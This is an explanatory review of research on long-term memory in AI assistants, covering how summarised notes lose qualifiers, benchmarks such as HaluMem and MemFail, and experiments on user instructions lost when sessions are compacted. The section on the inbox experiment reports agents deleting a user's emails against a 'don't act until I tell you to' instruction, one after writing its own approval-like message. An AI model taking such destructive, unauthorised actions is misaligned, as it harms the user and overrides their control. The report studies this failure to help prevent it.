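Garg and colleagues also ran the memory systems on four internal models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. Stronger models did not improve accuracy on most tasks and sometimes reduced it, partly because they could write wordy notes. The researchers conclude that the design of these systems limits them more than the model's intelligence does. They state this more strongly than their evidence supports, since three of the four models are small and all four are older than today's best.

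*MoM* (2026) found a similar result with a larger difference in model size. It compared memory writers with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, the same answering model scored 56.4 percent with either writer when it read the twelve memory cells nearest the question. The smaller writer tended to miss updates that users mentioned in passing.

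In *LazyMem* (2026), by contrast, a larger model did help. Three expert annotators traced each error to the stage where it began. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one reduced the errors caused by lost or distorted evidence from 13 to 7 on LongMemEval, and from 12 to 8 on LoCoMo. However, unlike an ordinary summariser, *LazyMem* condenses evidence after the question arrives. When Ruth asks about dinner, for example, the model can use her question to identify "after 6 pm" as relevant.

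The writing procedure may matter more than the size of the model. *Ground Truth First* (2026) audited memories written for 11 scripted users, whose facts the researchers knew in advance. A two-stage writer recorded 84.5 percent of the facts and made 4.0 errors per audit. A writer that extracted everything in one call recorded 74.6 percent and made 8.5 errors. The two-stage writer used about 4.6 times as many tokens when writing and still damaged about 15 percent of the facts.

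In the same audit, the assistant got 24.2 percent of questions wrong when the stored fact was distorted or absent, compared with 1.6 percent when it was recorded correctly. About three quarters of the faulty notes caused no error on the question asked, so checking only the replies would miss most of them.

Telling the writer what to preserve can also help. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a model could recover the right value from its memory when an earlier conclusion no longer matched the facts. As the space for notes shrank, a generic writer's success rate fell from 46 percent to zero. It kept the faulty conclusion and details that were striking but irrelevant, and dropped what the paper calls "the boring governing rule". A writer told to keep the source of each conclusion produced shorter notes, and its success rate stayed between 56 and 82 percent. A generic writer might also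 drop a dull rule like Ruth's "book nothing until I confirm".

The incomplete notes were also worse than no notes. A model given them repeated the wrong value in up to 39 percent of trials, while a model with an empty memory always declined to answer.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes a single case with a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned a third party's report into the plain statement "The user's home city is Asterhaven." Highlighting the passage in the source changed nothing. When the instructions told the model to pay attention to sources, it recorded that a third-party report had named the city, so it was evidently able to preserve the qualifier.

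### From invented characters to real users

Language models generated all of the *MemFail* datasets. Garg and colleagues checked every item by hand, but acknowledge that the conversations may be narrower than real ones. They intend the scores for diagnosing particular failures, not for predicting how a system would perform in use.

The conditional essays also concern Thorne, Gideon and other characters, whereas a personal assistant mainly records facts about its user. Designers may want a system to discard a stranger's hobby, so the test could exaggerate the losses. It could also understate them, because each essay is short and centres on one rule, while Ruth's qualifier has to survive an hour of talk about flights.

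None of the four systems is ChatGPT or Claude, and there appears to be no published rerun of *MemFail* on newer systems. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) calls *MemFail* the closest earlier work on diagnosing memory failures but doesn't use it as a baseline, because its own study covers faults outside summarising, storing and retrieving.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) comes closest to a replication, although it tests coding agents, not personal assistants. It includes Mem0, A-MEM and SimpleMem, plus a fourth system, MemoryOS. In 160 of 231 failures, the system had the relevant information and ranked it well enough, and the first fault was that the stored record was no longer in a usable form. In the other 71, the system lacked the information (37), ranked it too low (3), or retrieved a usable record that the agent failed to apply (31).

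*EvalMem* (2026) reports a conflicting result. In every setting across seven memory systems and three datasets, it attributed failures to retrieval more often than to any other stage. The disagreement may come partly from its categories, which distinguish facts that a system did not store, did not retrieve or did not use, and leave no obvious place for a fact stored without its condition. The questions also matter, because a system can answer a question about Ruth's diet correctly from "avoids dairy" unless the question mentions the time of day.

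*EdgeMem* (2026) traced 27 failures from the original messages to the final answer and found qualifiers lost in summarising, missed retrievals and dropped dates. A single failure often combined several of these errors, because each stage treated the previous stage's output as true.

### Why not store everything verbatim?

An obvious way to avoid losing conditions in summaries is to store the original text instead. Garg and colleagues include a baseline that does this, called Verbatim-RAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching stored text and adding it to a model's input. No language model rewrites the text before storage, so the baseline can't make a summary error.

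Verbatim storage can make retrieval harder if it produces long entries. Each embedding represents a whole entry, so the embedding of a long passage about flights, hotels and yoghurt may not be close to that of a question about yoghurt. Garg and colleagues found that large entries hurt retrieval on Coexisting-Facts, though more tokens per entry generally improved accuracy on the Hard conditional task. But verbatim entries aren't always long. A user's one-sentence preference is already short, and A-MEM's notes can be longer than the message they describe.

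*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that extracting facts from conversations made relevant memories easier to find, because each fact combines material from several turns into a statement that can closely match a question. But extraction also permanently discarded fine details.

Direct comparisons mostly favour keeping the original text. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared 512-character pieces of transcript with notes that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from batches of 40 turns. The plain transcript performed better, even though each note included a supporting quotation. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so this result would be weak evidence on its own.

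*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) is newer and separates the stages better. In its control, the answering model received the original conversations containing the evidence and scored 61.6 percent. With each of two systems that kept the raw text, it scored 57.5 percent. With seven stores of rewritten material, it scored 7.6 to 29.4 points below the control, even when it had access to the complete store. Some of that gap may reflect the difficulty of using evidence scattered through a long input, since the raw-text systems also scored below the control.

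In *MoM*, answers based on raw conversation turns were 69.2 percent accurate, compared with 56.4 percent for answers based on written memories. But the raw turns still led to outdated answers for 24.1 percent of the updates that could produce one, compared with 20.4 percent for the smaller memory writer and 25.9 percent for the larger one.

Keeping more of the original conversation also helps preserve who said what. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) asked memory systems for the source of stored information and then inspected each error by hand. Mem0 had lost the source from its store in 20 cases and A-MEM in 2, while the two made about the same number of errors reading stored information (7 for Mem0 and 6 for A-MEM). *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) recommends keeping the assistant's messages as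 well as the user's, because they can contain a clearer version of what the two agreed. That would help with the hotel style Ruth accepts by saying "yes, always that kind".

But storing raw text can cause errors too. The largest single cause of degraded records in *VibeMemBench* was "instruction pollution", with 64 cases, compared with 29 for over-general rewriting. *VibeMemBench* traced the instruction pollution mainly to verbatim storage without a filter. An old instruction may have applied only to the task at hand, and a stored transcript may not make that clear. If Ruth once typed "keep it under £100" about a single hotel, an assistant that retrieves the line a year later could apply it to every trip.

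A transcript is also harder for the user to correct. Ruth could read ten short notes and fix one, but she is unlikely to review a year of conversations.

Keeping both the short notes and the original passages would avoid some of these problems. The assistant could search the notes, then read the original passage before acting on a note. This would use more tokens, and the assistant could still miss the right note or find an outdated passage. But if the note were shortened to "avoids dairy", the original passage would still contain "after 6 pm".

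## Comparing stored memories with an answer key

Each essay in *MemFail* centres on one character and a handful of facts, which is too little to test how much of a user's life a memory system records over years of conversation, or whether it updates its memories when the user's tastes change. Testing those things requires a long conversation history and an answer key, a list prepared in advance of what a correct memory should contain. *HaluMem*, which Chen, Niu and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, provides both for 20 simulated users.

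### Simulated users with known preferences

The team settled what each user wanted, and when, before generating any conversations. The work had six stages:

1. **Profile.** Rules turned a short character sketch into a draft profile, which GPT-4o checked and refined. Each user received six to eight randomly assigned preferences in areas such as food, music and film.
2. **Life outline.** Career events drive changes in the user's job, health and relationships. Preferences change separately and at random.
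3. **Events.** Each change becomes a dated event with a cause. Martin Mark, a simulated healthcare director who loves Labradors, spends time with a friend's golden retriever and comes to favour that breed.
4. **Answer key.** A language model writes the items that a memory system should record. Each item has an importance weight, and each update also names the version it replaces.
5. **Conversations.** A model writes the dialogue and adds distractors, which are false claims about the user that the assistant makes and the user doesn't respond to. It then checks the items against the finished dialogue.
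6. **Questions.** The set has 3,467 questions, each linked to the items that support its answer.

The key has 14,948 items, including 3,122 updates and 2,648 distractors that a system should not store. About 61 percent are "persona memories", which cover identity, habits and beliefs as well as preferences. In the Medium version, each user has about 70 sessions and 160,000 tokens of conversation. The Long version uses the same key but pads each history to about a million tokens with irrelevant material, such as maths problems.

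Eight annotators reviewed 700 sessions, over half of the Medium set, and judged 95.7 percent of the items and questions correct. Under their guidelines, they had to check whether the conversation supported each item but not whether the key was complete, so the key may lack some preferences the users expressed.

The preferences also look simpler than Ruth's. In the published profile, each one is something Martin likes or dislikes, with a reason. None has a condition like "after 6 pm" or is a standing instruction like "book nothing until I confirm". HaluMem is therefore better for finding omissions, reversals and inventions than for finding lost qualifiers.

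### Inspecting the store after every session

Most earlier tests of long-term memory ask their questions after the last conversation, so they can miss errors that disappear before then. If a system wrongly stores "hates window seats" in March and corrects it in June, a test in December misses the false entry, which lasted three months. HaluMem feeds in the sessions in order. After each session that has items in the answer key, it compares the new entries with those items, checks any updates and asks the related questions.

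Final answers are also a poor guide to what a system has stored. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B the correct memories from HaluMem's answer key for eight users. The model still answered only 64.0 percent of 1,438 questions correctly, and it scored 34.4 percent on questions that required applying a known preference to a new situation.

Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and a stronger one would presumably do better. But some of the questions have rather arbitrary answers. For example, the expected answer to a question about what new physical activity Martin might like to try is "Other extreme sports". A model that suggested rock climbing could be marked wrong even if it had read a perfect note about Martin.

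Auditors can inspect a memory store only if they can read its entries. Chen and colleagues could not score the memories that Zep, a memory service, extracted from each session because Zep had no interface for listing them. Fang and colleagues' main system trains memories into the model's parameters, so it has no written entries to compare with an answer key.

### The formulas, applied to Ruth's notes

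GPT-4o, the LLM judge, gave each item in the key a coverage score *s*: 1 if the stored entries covered it fully, 0.5 if they covered part of it and 0 if they missed it or got it wrong. It also gave each stored entry an accuracy score *a*: 1 if the conversation or the key supported everything in it, 0.5 if they supported only part and 0 if they supported none.

Suppose Ruth also says that she loves sushi, which gives her five preferences. The summariser correctly stores that she likes window seats, loves sushi and may become vegetarian. It shortens the dairy rule to "avoids dairy", for which the judge gives half credit on both scores, and it omits the booking instruction. It also invents two entries, "likes boutique hotels" and "is lactose intolerant". The store now has six entries. Four concern subjects in the answer key, and HaluMem calls these "target memories".

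| Measure | Formula | Ruth's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Items fully stored ÷ items in the key | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Weighted recall | Sum of (importance × *s*) ÷ sum of importance | 3.5 ÷ 5 = 70%, if all items are equally important |
| Accuracy | Sum of *a* ÷ all stored entries | 3.5 ÷ 6 = 58% |
| Target precision | Sum of *a* for target memories ÷ number of target memories | 3.5 ÷ 4 = 87.5% |
| F1 | 2 × recall × target precision ÷ (recall + target precision) | 1.05 ÷ 1.475 = 71% |
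| False-memory resistance | Distractors ignored ÷ all distractors | 0 ÷ 1 = 0%, counting the hotels as a distractor |

F1, which is meant to summarise extraction in one number, does not count invented preferences on subjects outside the key. If the summariser had invented ten more such preferences for Ruth, accuracy would have dropped from 58 to 22 percent, while F1 would have stayed at 71 percent.

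### How the judge scores entries outside the key

A summariser may also store something true that the answer key omits, such as the month of Ruth's trip. Under the judge's instructions, printed in an appendix to *HaluMem*, such an entry gets full marks for accuracy because the conversation supports it, but it is excluded from target precision.

The judge decides whether an entry is a target memory by its subject alone, ignoring its value and whether it expresses a like or a dislike. A reversal such as "hates window seats" therefore counts as a target memory and lowers target precision. An invented entry can count too. If the summariser had written "avoids peanuts" instead of "is lactose intolerant", the judge might have decided that it had the same subject as the dairy rule, in which case target precision would have been 70 percent.

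Recall is scored more leniently, because the judge gives credit for the best entry when stored entries conflict. A store that contained both "hates window seats" and "prefers window seats" would get full recall credit for Ruth's current preference. The conflicting entry would lower only the precision and accuracy scores.

A lost qualifier may not affect accuracy. The judge could give "avoids dairy" full marks because Ruth does avoid dairy, at least sometimes. Accuracy would then be 67 percent and target precision 100 percent, and only the two recall scores would reflect the missing hour.

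### Results for six memory systems

These are the percentages for the Medium set. Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that also records relations between people and things.

| System | Recall | Weighted recall | Accuracy | Target precision | F1 | False-memory resistance | Persona memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 84.8 | 59.6 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 44.9 | 59.8 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 | 87.2 | 57.9 | 55.7 | 33.7 |
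| Mem0 | 42.9 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 33.7 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 64.8 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 25.9 | 32.3 | 92.2 | 25.1 | 80.8 | 13.4 |
| Zep | – | – | – | – | – | – | 49.8 (updates only) |

Only MemOS stored more than half of the items in full. No system reached 62 percent accuracy. A partly supported entry earns half a mark, so Mem0's accuracy of 60.9 percent means that between 39 and 78 percent of its entries contained something unsupported or contradictory.

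According to the published counts, Mem0 wrote 16,291 entries, of which 10,556 were target memories. For both percentages to be right, the other 5,735 entries must have averaged only about 14 percent accuracy. The same calculation for MemOS also gives about 14 percent. The systems may have stored a lot of unsupported material, or GPT-4o may have rarely given credit for true entries outside the key, despite its instructions. The paper has no breakdown that would show which explanation is right.

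Weighted recall is well above plain recall for every system. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems prioritise important items, but half marks for partly stored items also raise weighted recall, as they did for Ruth. If every item were equally important, Mem0's 22-point gap would mean that it had stored 44 percent of the items only in part. The true share is unknown but would be useful to know, because a preference stored without its qualifier would often count as partly stored.

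HaluMem's persona column, which covers both new items and updates, is the closest it comes to a score for preferences. Chen and colleagues conclude that stable personal traits are slightly easier to capture than events or relationships. Mem0 fits that pattern, with scores of 33.7 percent on persona memories, 29.7 percent on events and 27.8 percent on relationships, but MemOS did worst on persona memories.

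On the Long set, Mem0's recall fell to 3.2 percent and its score for persona memories to 3.0 percent, although the answer key was the same. It wrote only 2,433 entries and took a quarter of the time it had needed for the much shorter Medium set, so it seems to have largely stopped recording. *MemFail* found a similar weakness when Mem0 processed long texts. Both tests used the design that Mem0 replaced in April 2026. MemOS's recall rose to 81.9 percent on the Long set, but its accuracy fell to 43.8 percent.

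### Why so few updates are wrong

HaluMem sorts each update in the key into one of three main outcomes and divides each count by the total number of updates. An update is correct if the new version is complete and has replaced the old one. It is wrong if the system wrote something new that contains a factual error or contradiction. It is missed if the system wrote nothing new on the subject or left out key information. The fifth column below shows wrong updates as a share of those that were either correct or wrong, a figure the paper does not give.

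| System (Medium set) | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62.1% | 0.42% | 37.5% | 0.7% | 67.2% |
| Zep | 47.3% | 0.42% | 52.3% | 0.9% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 25.5% | 0.45% | 74.0% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 24.5% | 0.26% | 75.2% | 1.1% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 16.4% | 1.15% | 82.5% | 6.6% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 5.2% | 0.55% | 94.3% | 9.6% | 35.3% |

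The "wrong" column understates how often memory systems garble a change of preference when they try to record it, because its rates are percentages of all updates, including those the systems never attempted. Mem0 got 0.45 percent of all updates wrong, which is about 1.7 percent of those it attempted. Memobase had a similar overall rate, but nearly one in ten of its attempts went wrong. The lowest rate in the results is Mem0's 0.03 percent on the Long set, where it missed 98.5 percent of updates. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about these low rates.

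The recalculated figures are probably still too low. If Ruth said that she now prefers window seats on short flights and the system stored "prefers window seats", the judge could record a missed update because the entry lacks key information. Some attempted updates that lost a qualifier are therefore counted as missed. Some correct updates may be too, since the judge saw only the ten entries that the system retrieved as most relevant.

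For users, the missed updates are the larger problem. If the system had stored the old preference, the assistant will keep using it even though it is outdated. Chen and colleagues think many updates failed because the system had never stored the original preference. In that case, the assistant has no record of either version.

### Storing more also means storing the assistant's mistakes

Systems that stored more of the answer key usually stored more distractors too. On the Medium set, Memobase recalled only 15 percent of the items but ignored 81 percent of the distractors. MemOS recalled 74 percent of the items and ignored 45 percent of the distractors.

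A system that stored nothing would get a perfect resistance score, so the score means little without recall. The same problem affects questions about things the user never mentioned, where the right answer is that the assistant doesn't know. According to *HaluMem*'s code repository, Mem0's score on these questions rose on the Long set, from 85.0 to 86.4 percent, while its score for recalling basic facts fell from 40.2 to 7.8 percent.

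More recent systems have much better recall. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to decide whether to store a piece of information, wait for more, search existing memories or ignore it. On the Medium set, the model's recall was 96.6 percent, and 94.6 percent of updates were correct. But it ignored only 19.2 percent of the distractors, which are false claims made by the assistant, and stored the rest. The paper's results table marks a lower score on this measure as better. This appears to be a mistake, because the table copies its figures for the older systems from HaluMem, where higher is better.

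The same model scored 92.0 percent on accuracy, which is surprisingly high for a system that stored so many false claims. The score may be high because HaluMem's instructions let the judge find support anywhere in the conversation, without excluding the assistant's messages. If the assistant says that Ruth loves boutique hotels, the judge could treat that as evidence for the entry.

Its final answers were correct 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for MemOS, which had stored far less of the answer key. Someone who looked only at the final answers would have ranked the two stores in the wrong order for recall and updates.

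High recall doesn't always come with such low resistance to distractors. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, tested MOSAIC, a system that checks each new fact against related memories before saving it. On the Medium set, it recalled 83.9 percent of the items and ignored 69.7 percent of the distractors, possibly because the check caught claims that contradicted what the user had said earlier. On the Long set, recall rose to 90.7 percent, but resistance fell to 35.6 percent.

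On the Medium set, MOSAIC updated 55.8 percent of the changed items correctly and 2.85 percent incorrectly, so about 4.9 percent of the updates it attempted were wrong. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports 46.8 percent of updates correct and 48.6 percent missed. Newer systems did better than Mem0, which updated 25.5 percent correctly, but all except the one that Kang and colleagues trained still missed a large share of updates on this set.

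### Who ran the test, and which scores are comparable

Six of *HaluMem*'s nine authors work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, the best-scoring system. MemOS also seems to have been added later, since *HaluMem*'s page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, summarises results for the other systems and lists those for MemOS as forthcoming. This doesn't show that the team favoured MemOS, and the data and code are public. But the company had the answer key before it published its own system's score, so an independent rerun would be more convincing.

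Fang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, provide a partial one. In their test on eight users from the Long set, MemOS-style retrieval led to correct answers 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for MemOS in the original paper. But they used a smaller answering model and retrieved five entries instead of 20, so the gap is weak evidence of whether the original figure was fair.

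MemTensor also developed *MemReader*, and four of its six authors worked on HaluMem. Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and judge the answers, but compared their results with the original scores, which used GPT-4o for both tasks. Zhao and colleagues likewise ran MOSAIC on a newer Qwen model and took the other systems' scores from the original paper. Their row for the Long set combines two separate runs and has fewer than a third as many stored entries as their Medium run. They don't explain the difference, even though both sets have the same answer key.

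Papers also name the measures differently. *NLPG* (2026) lists HaluMem's target precision under the heading "Memory Accuracy", so Mem0's accuracy appears to be 86.3 percent instead of 60.9 percent. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) calculates F1 from completeness and "Memory Accuracy". If the term means accuracy over all entries there, the F1 for Ruth's notes would be 59 percent instead of 71 percent.

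### Transactions that never happened

An invention that comes from a distractor can easily be traced to something the assistant said, but some inventions have no such source. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, found examples by testing agents on tasks for which people would keep organised notes. In one type of task, during a long conversation that includes unrelated messages, friends report what they have paid for one another, and the agent must then work out who owes what.

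Shutova and colleagues scored only the final answers, so that they could compare systems with different kinds of store. To explain the failures, they then used a language model to look for differences between runs and checked its findings by hand. The agent they examined, Mem-agent, keeps its memory in text files. They found three kinds of error in its records of payments:

- The agent left transactions out, which was the most common error.
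- It recorded one transaction twice. A single payment of €18 by Bob became both "drinks" and "beers at the pub".
- It recorded a payment that nobody had made. The file said that Alice had paid €15 for Bob's sandwich, but the word "sandwich" appears nowhere in the dataset, and no transaction in that task has the same payer and amount.

The agent also merged two museum visits, costing €45 and €48, into a single entry. A memory system could merge two similar preferences in the same way. A reviewer could trace the inventions in Ruth's notes because they all began with something in the conversation, such as the friend's peanut-free recipe. The sandwich is harder to explain because nothing in the payment messages points to it.

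The agent handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but rare errors add up over a long history. If each update independently had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 63 percent after 100 updates and 95 percent after 300. In a trial with Gemini 3 Pro, the agent worked out the right settlement in 73 percent of cases with 10 transactions but only 20 percent with 50. In the main test, which used longer histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 16 percent right, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 got none right.

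These scores are harsh because one bad entry usually makes the whole settlement wrong. A false preference does less damage, since "likes boutique hotels" doesn't change what Ruth's notes say about dairy. But an invented preference may go unnoticed, while an accounting error produces a total that someone can check.

Shutova and colleagues also tested whether agents could track changes, such as a user moving to another city. Sometimes the agent acknowledged a change in the conversation but didn't record it. If Ruth told her assistant that she now prefers window seats and it replied that it would remember, she would have no reason to check the note.

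## Experiments on instructions lost when a long session is summarised

An assistant can also acknowledge an instruction, follow it for an hour and then lose it within the same session. After compaction, any instruction the summary omits is gone from the model's input. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and what the assistant does afterwards.

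### The inbox experiment

The team based its first experiment on a February 2026 incident in which OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, reportedly began deleting a user's emails after compaction. They gave an inbox of 460 emails to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked it to suggest which ones to delete. The request included the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool, and nothing except that instruction prevented it from deleting emails.

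The inbox held about 157,000 tokens of text, and the software compacted the session once, when the session passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then typed a phrase, such as "Keep going", that did not authorise a deletion.

The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the scripted user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

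The instruction survived in the summary in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8 percent). In the other 47 sessions without the instruction, the agent deleted nothing, so a count of deletions alone would have missed those losses.

The sample is smaller than it appears, because the team compacted only 20 sessions and continued each one with five different phrases. The 25 surviving instructions therefore come from five distinct summaries, and the clean record before compaction comes from 20 runs. The agent is also further through its task after compaction, which might make it more ready to act. The comparison between 30 and 13 is fairer because both groups started from the same summaries and mailboxes.

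Thirteen sessions still went wrong with the instruction in the latest message. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A reminder added to such a summary conflicts with its incorrect description of the task. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

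### Planting instructions in long conversations

To test more instructions, Wang and colleagues built an evaluation called CONPACT. It covers five types of what they call side constraints, which are requirements or preferences that govern how an assistant does a task for the rest of the session. Removing one doesn't change the goal of the task.

| Type | What it limits | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
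| Action | What the assistant may do | Draft emails, but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never put the user's phone number in a file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several acceptable options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

Ruth's instruction to "book nothing until I confirm" is an action constraint, whereas liking window seats is a preference, because any seat would get her to her destination.

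The team wrote 15 constraints, three of each type, and inserted each one into 50 long histories in each of three settings, giving 750 tests per setting. Each history was about 100,000 tokens long. In the chat setting, a history joined about 128 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection, arranged so that neighbouring topics were similar. In the tool-use setting, Hermes Agent, it joined about seven agent sessions. In the research setting, OpenResearcher, it was a single long task with one user message. The constraint came at the end of the first user message, after the phrase "For the rest of this session", except when the team was testing position or wording.

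The team then shortened each history in six ways. One method kept only the last five turns. Another, LLMLingua-2, used a small classifier to decide which tokens to keep. The other four used an open-weight language model to write a summary from one of two published prompts. Under Anthropic's prompt, the summary should include anything that would help the model continue. The prompt from Pi, an open-source coding agent, has a heading for "Constraints & Preferences". OpenClaw uses the Pi prompt, as did the inbox experiment, where the instruction about deletions was lost despite that heading. The team also tested GPT-5.4-mini with both prompts, on a smaller set of 220,000-token histories.

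An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether each constraint was still present. It accepted paraphrased or shortened versions unless the wording was too weak for an assistant to recover the rule. Retention in CONPACT therefore mainly measures omission. If a summary shortened Ruth's dairy rule to "avoid dairy", the judge might well count it as retained.

### Compliance and effective retention

Keeping a constraint matters only if the assistant then follows it. To measure compliance, the team gave a model the shortened history and a question with two possible responses, one of which broke the constraint. For example, the user asks the assistant to email Sarah, and the model chooses between showing a draft and sending the message. Guessing would produce about 50 percent compliance, so a raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

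The team used four conditions. These are the results for Hermes Agent when gpt-oss-120b wrote the summaries with the Pi prompt:

| What the answering model received | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the constraint | 46.1% |
| Full history, with the constraint | 65.1% |
| Summary of the history that contained the constraint | 60.7% |
| Summary, with the constraint added at the end | 98.4% |

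Effective retention is the share of the possible improvement that survives compaction:

Effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint added at the end − compliance without the constraint)

Effective retention here is (60.7 − 46.1) ÷ (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean that the constraint kept its full effect after compaction, and zero would mean that it had no effect. Very low scores are hard to interpret. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the constraints on Hermes Agent but still scored 7.5 percent, presumably because shortening the history itself changed some answers.

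The second row of the table shows that most of the shortfall was present before compaction. A model given the entire history, including the constraint, complied only 65.1 percent of the time, or about 36 percent on the same scale. When Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 E4B answered the questions instead, they complied more often when given a summary than when given the full history. Qwen3-30B went from 45.7 to 59.8 percent, although the summaries in that test had kept fewer than one constraint in five. These smaller models seem to have almost ignored an instruction 100,000 tokens back.

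Compaction looked worse in a second test, where gpt-oss-120b wrote its own reply or called a tool for six of the constraints. Of the cases the judge could classify, the model complied in 73.4 percent with the full history, 31.8 percent after compaction, and 27.8 percent with no constraint at all. This task is closer to what an agent does than choosing between two answers, so the multiple-choice scores probably understate the damage.

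### How many constraints survived

The table shows the percentage of planted constraints that were still present after compaction.

| Method | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
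| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline result, 17 percent, is the average of all 24 figures, which cover very different methods and history lengths. The two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept almost nothing, the open-weight summarisers averaged 9 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50 percent on histories more than twice as long. The overall average is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a current product will remember an instruction.

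The best prompt depended on the setting. With GPT-5.4-mini, the Pi prompt kept 98 percent of constraints on OpenResearcher but under 7 percent on WildChat, where the Anthropic prompt kept 28.3 percent. A WildChat history joins separate conversations and changes subject so often that an instruction from the first one may seem to have expired, even if it begins with "For the rest of this session". But this can't fully explain the losses, because the open-weight models also lost most constraints on OpenResearcher, where each history was one continuous task.

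Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint helped. On WildChat, adding this instruction to the Anthropic prompt raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B, though both models still omitted more than 60 percent of the constraints.

Planted constraints may be easier to lose than real ones because they are unrelated to the surrounding task. The team also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, which are requests to fix or change software, along with the coding sessions in which agents had worked on those issues. One constraint was to ignore certain error messages about tracing. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of these constraints. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5 percent, far more than in the planted tests, because agents sometimes repeated the constraint as they worked.

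### Length, position and wording

Summaries of longer histories lost more instructions. On Hermes Agent, retention reached about 90 percent with histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as they grew to 100,000. The summaries hardly grew. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about the short histories and 631 about the long ones. Across the tests at 100,000 tokens, the summary was on average 182 times smaller than the original, which leaves little room for details such as a sentence about confirming before booking. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but it would also mean compacting more often, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the tradeoff is worthwhile over a full session.

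Constraints stated later survived more often. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on Hermes Agent, retention was 36 percent when the constraint was in the first user message, 57 percent in the middle one and 80 percent in the last. The team attributes this to how close the constraint is to the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the history supports this explanation. Retention rose to 59 percent for the first message and 70 percent for the middle one, but only to 81 percent for the last, which was already next to the request. In the much shorter conversations that Ramnath and colleagues annotated, summaries tended to miss the middle turns.

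This is unfortunate for anyone who states the ground rules first, as people generally do.

Emphasising a constraint moderately improved retention. On Hermes Agent with the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1 percent of constraints stated without emphasis. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5 percent, "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22.0 percent, and both together raised it to 24.1 percent. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten mentions, and the benefit levelled off at around thirty.

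Preferences were among the best-kept types, but the best method in that comparison, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, averaged 36 percent. The comparison evidently leaves out GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 64 percent over all types with the same prompt. Much of the advantage came from OpenResearcher. Process constraints did worst on average. With only three examples of each type, some of these differences may reflect the sentences the team chose. A preference for metric units is also simpler than most of Ruth's.

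### Keeping the constraints on a separate list

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep lasting instructions in a separate list instead of relying on the summary to preserve them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still hold if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It writes each one as a single sentence and adds it to the list. The model also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward", and the existing list, so that it doesn't add duplicates. After compaction, the software appends the list to the summary.

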